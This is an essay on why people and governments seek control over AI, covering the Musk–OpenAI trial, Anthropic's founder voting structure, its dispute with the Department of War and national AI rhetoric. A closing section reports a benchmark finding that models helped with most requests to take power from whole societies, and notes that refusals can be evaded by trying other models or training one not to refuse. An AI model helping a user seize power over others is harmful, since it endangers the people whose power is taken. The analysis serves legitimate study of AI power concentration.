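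The entry is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, and equally strong evidence that he wanted to be free of Musk. The second motive fits the nine studies in which a desire for autonomy predicted ambition better than a desire for influence did. In his notes from November, which OpenAI published, Brockman recorded Musk telling him that nobody would give them the billions they needed. He wrote that if they raised the money anyway, they would prove to Musk that they could beat him at one of his own strengths. Brockman wanted recognition from someone he admired and didn't control, and this made him want to raise money, which is one of the harmless outlets for ambition that Fukuyama had in mind.

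Several witnesses talked about Altman's conduct rather than his motives. OpenAI's board had dismissed him in November 2023, and former director Helen Toner said it had been worried about his honesty and candour and his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. He also said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

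A chief executive might resist oversight because he wants power, because he wants to move faster than his rivals, or because he thinks the directors don't understand the business. In Altman's case, the outcome is easier to interpret than the motive. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. His return, like Napoleon's fall, depended on whether the people under him would keep following him. The employees' support needn't have been devotion, since many of them owned shares in OpenAI. Sutskever said he had signed the letter supporting Altman to keep the company from being destroyed.

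On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted their finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders were after money, as Musk says, or whether Musk was trying to harm a competitor, as OpenAI's leaders say. Musk promised to appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

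### How Anthropic's founders keep control

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public revealed an unusual division of control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. A separate trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the board.

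Anthropic says in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, it also warns investors that the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own and that new shares won't dilute those votes. The stated purpose of this voting structure is to protect the company's mission from pressure for profit. It would also make it harder for anyone else to take over the company.

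Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This is some evidence against greed as their main motive, but a founder whose stake was worth $20 billion would still keep $4 billion. The pledge also doesn't affect their votes, so it is little help in judging how much they want control.

The equal votes are more informative, because a chief executive who wanted to be recognised as superior to his colleagues would probably not accept one vote in seven. But the seven still rank above everyone else in the company. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, has no vote.

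The best test of the founders' motives would be a serious disagreement with the trust. Suppose the trust's directors decided that the mission required a new chief executive. Founders who cared mainly about the mission would have a reason to give way if the directors argued well, while those who cared mainly about control would look for a way to keep the current one. The two motives would still be hard to tell apart, because the founders believe they are the right stewards and could sincerely think that the directors were wrong.

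Anthropic's long-term plans don't fit well with a wish for personal rule. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' special votes will disappear once most of them have gone. The board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so an outsider who won every open election would normally need at least two years to replace most of the board. And if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission got hold of the trust's special share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit. The founders are giving up their own control in the long run, but they want their purpose to survive them. Ideology gives rulers a stronger reason to seek permanence than recognition does, and the founders seem to have a milder version of that wish for permanence.

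In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, though he worried more about the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted that naming AI companies was awkward for the head of one. Such an admission is more credible than a boast, but it may also win him trust, and he doesn't risk losing votes by making it.

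### What governments say about leading the world

The American and Chinese governments both talk about AI as a contest for rank. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order therefore presents dominance as a means to those ends. The administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, also promises economic and military benefits to whoever leads, but it compares the contest with the space race, which the United States entered largely for prestige.

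In July 2017, China's State Council published its own plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan too mentioned competitiveness and security. Officials in both countries may have fitted their words to their audiences, as Sazonov probably did in 1914. Finance officials want to hear about growth, and voters may prefer to hear about winning. Vladimir Putin was blunter than either government in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He was talking about power, though, and added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly.

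A state's wish to lead can frighten others, whatever its motive. The day after China published its plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper report about it and wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and thought OpenAI should become a company the following year and eventually a government project.

Some choices would help observers tell a government's motives apart. A government that mainly wanted security would have a reason to hide its best AI systems, as the United States hid the atomic bomb until it used one, while a government that wanted recognition would announce them. A government that wanted security might also gladly accept an agreement to stay only as strong as its rival, if both sides could verify it. A government that wanted to be recognised as superior would refuse, but a weaker one that wanted recognition as an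 equal might value the agreement even more than one that wanted security. If a foreign model was cheaper and just as good, a government that wanted only economic growth would let its companies use it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it would normally give suppliers with ties to an enemy. Anthropic sued, and Sherwood News reported in June that the case was ongoing.

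Anthropic said it objected to the two uses because they were dangerous or wrong. The department said a supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. But OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, and Altman said it included limits on the same two uses. If the limits were the same, the dispute would seem to be about who had to give way in public, and recognition would be a good explanation. But the limits may have differed, because OpenAI had accepted use for any lawful purpose and relied partly on existing law to rule out the two uses. So the department may simply have got more of what it wanted from OpenAI.

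The administration acted against Anthropic again in June, days after the company released two new models. Citing national security, the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Fear of misuse or hostility to the company explains the order better than concern for national prestige, which would have given the government little reason to take a leading American product off the world market. Officials gave few specifics, so it is hard to tell whether fear or hostility is the better explanation.

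The table shows how each of four motives could account for the main decisions in these disputes:

| Decision | Recognition | Money | Fear of rivals | Belief in a mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk asks for control of OpenAI | He wants people to know he is in charge | Control protects his investment | A divided company would lose to Google | He trusts only himself to use AI well |
| Brockman resists him | He wants to prove himself to Musk | He can get rich without Musk | Musk may start a competitor inside Tesla | Nobody should control AGI alone |
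| Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes | They want others to see them as its stewards | They can protect the value of their shares | A hostile buyer might take over | Investors might abandon the mission |
| Anthropic refuses two military uses | It will be admired for standing firm | Some customers and staff will prefer it | Explains little, since a rival can take the contract | The uses are dangerous or wrong |
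| Governments try to lead in AI | They want other states to rank them first | AI will bring growth and taxes | An enemy might get there first | Their political system should shape AI |

Every row has at least three plausible entries. Fear of rivals is probably the best-supported motive, because several sides express it in private messages as well as public ones. But people may exaggerate a rival's ambitions to justify their own, and they may sincerely believe the exaggeration.

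### Are promises to share power cheap?

Some of these actors have made promises that seem unlikely from a person who wanted permanent control. Musk said his control of the new company would be temporary, and Anthropic's founders gave a trust the power to choose most of the board. A developer could also let outside evaluators examine its models. However, a promise requires no sacrifice until someone has to keep it, so it may be weak evidence of motives.

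How much we can learn from a promise depends on whether people with bad intentions would make it too. Suppose 50 of 100 developers secretly want permanent control, and the other 50 would all let evaluators in. If the evaluators could see only what the company chose to show them, perhaps 40 of the power-seekers would let them in as well. Power-seekers would then be about 44% of the 90 developers who accepted evaluators, only slightly less than the original 50%. If the evaluators could go wherever they liked, publish without permission and stay even when the company wanted them gone, perhaps only 5 of the power-seekers would agree, and they would be about 9% of the 55 developers who accepted.

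OpenAI's history suggests that even sincere promises may not last. Its founders announced in 2015 that it would have no obligation to generate financial returns. They may well have meant it, but by 2017 they had concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, which was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. OpenAI says that its non-profit still controls the company and owns a stake worth about $130 billion, so part of the original structure remains.

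Some people avoid making promises they may not keep. In November 2017 Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit. Brockman wrote in his notes that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a company with a social purpose). OpenAI says this is why the two never accepted Musk's terms. Musk's lawyers used the same notes to argue that the two were hiding their plans from him. Both accounts could be true, since a person can avoid lying and still keep quiet about what he wants.

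### Would AI systems refuse to help?

Motives would matter less if AI systems refused to help people take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests that would shift power. The models refused 3.1% of the requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from others. Of the latter, they refused 13.8% when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

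The models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because some requests were set in fiction and none specified any means, so a helpful answer might have described how to win an election. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, sent each request as a single message and relied on one AI model to judge the answers. That model did, however, agree with the majority of human judges on 88% of the 60 answers they checked.

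Refusals by a few models wouldn't stop a determined user, who could try another. If three models each refused 41.3% of such requests independently, all three would refuse only about 7% of them (0.413^3 ≈ 0.07). The true figure is probably higher, since models tend to refuse the same sorts of request. A developer that wanted to take power could avoid refusals more easily by training its own model not to refuse.
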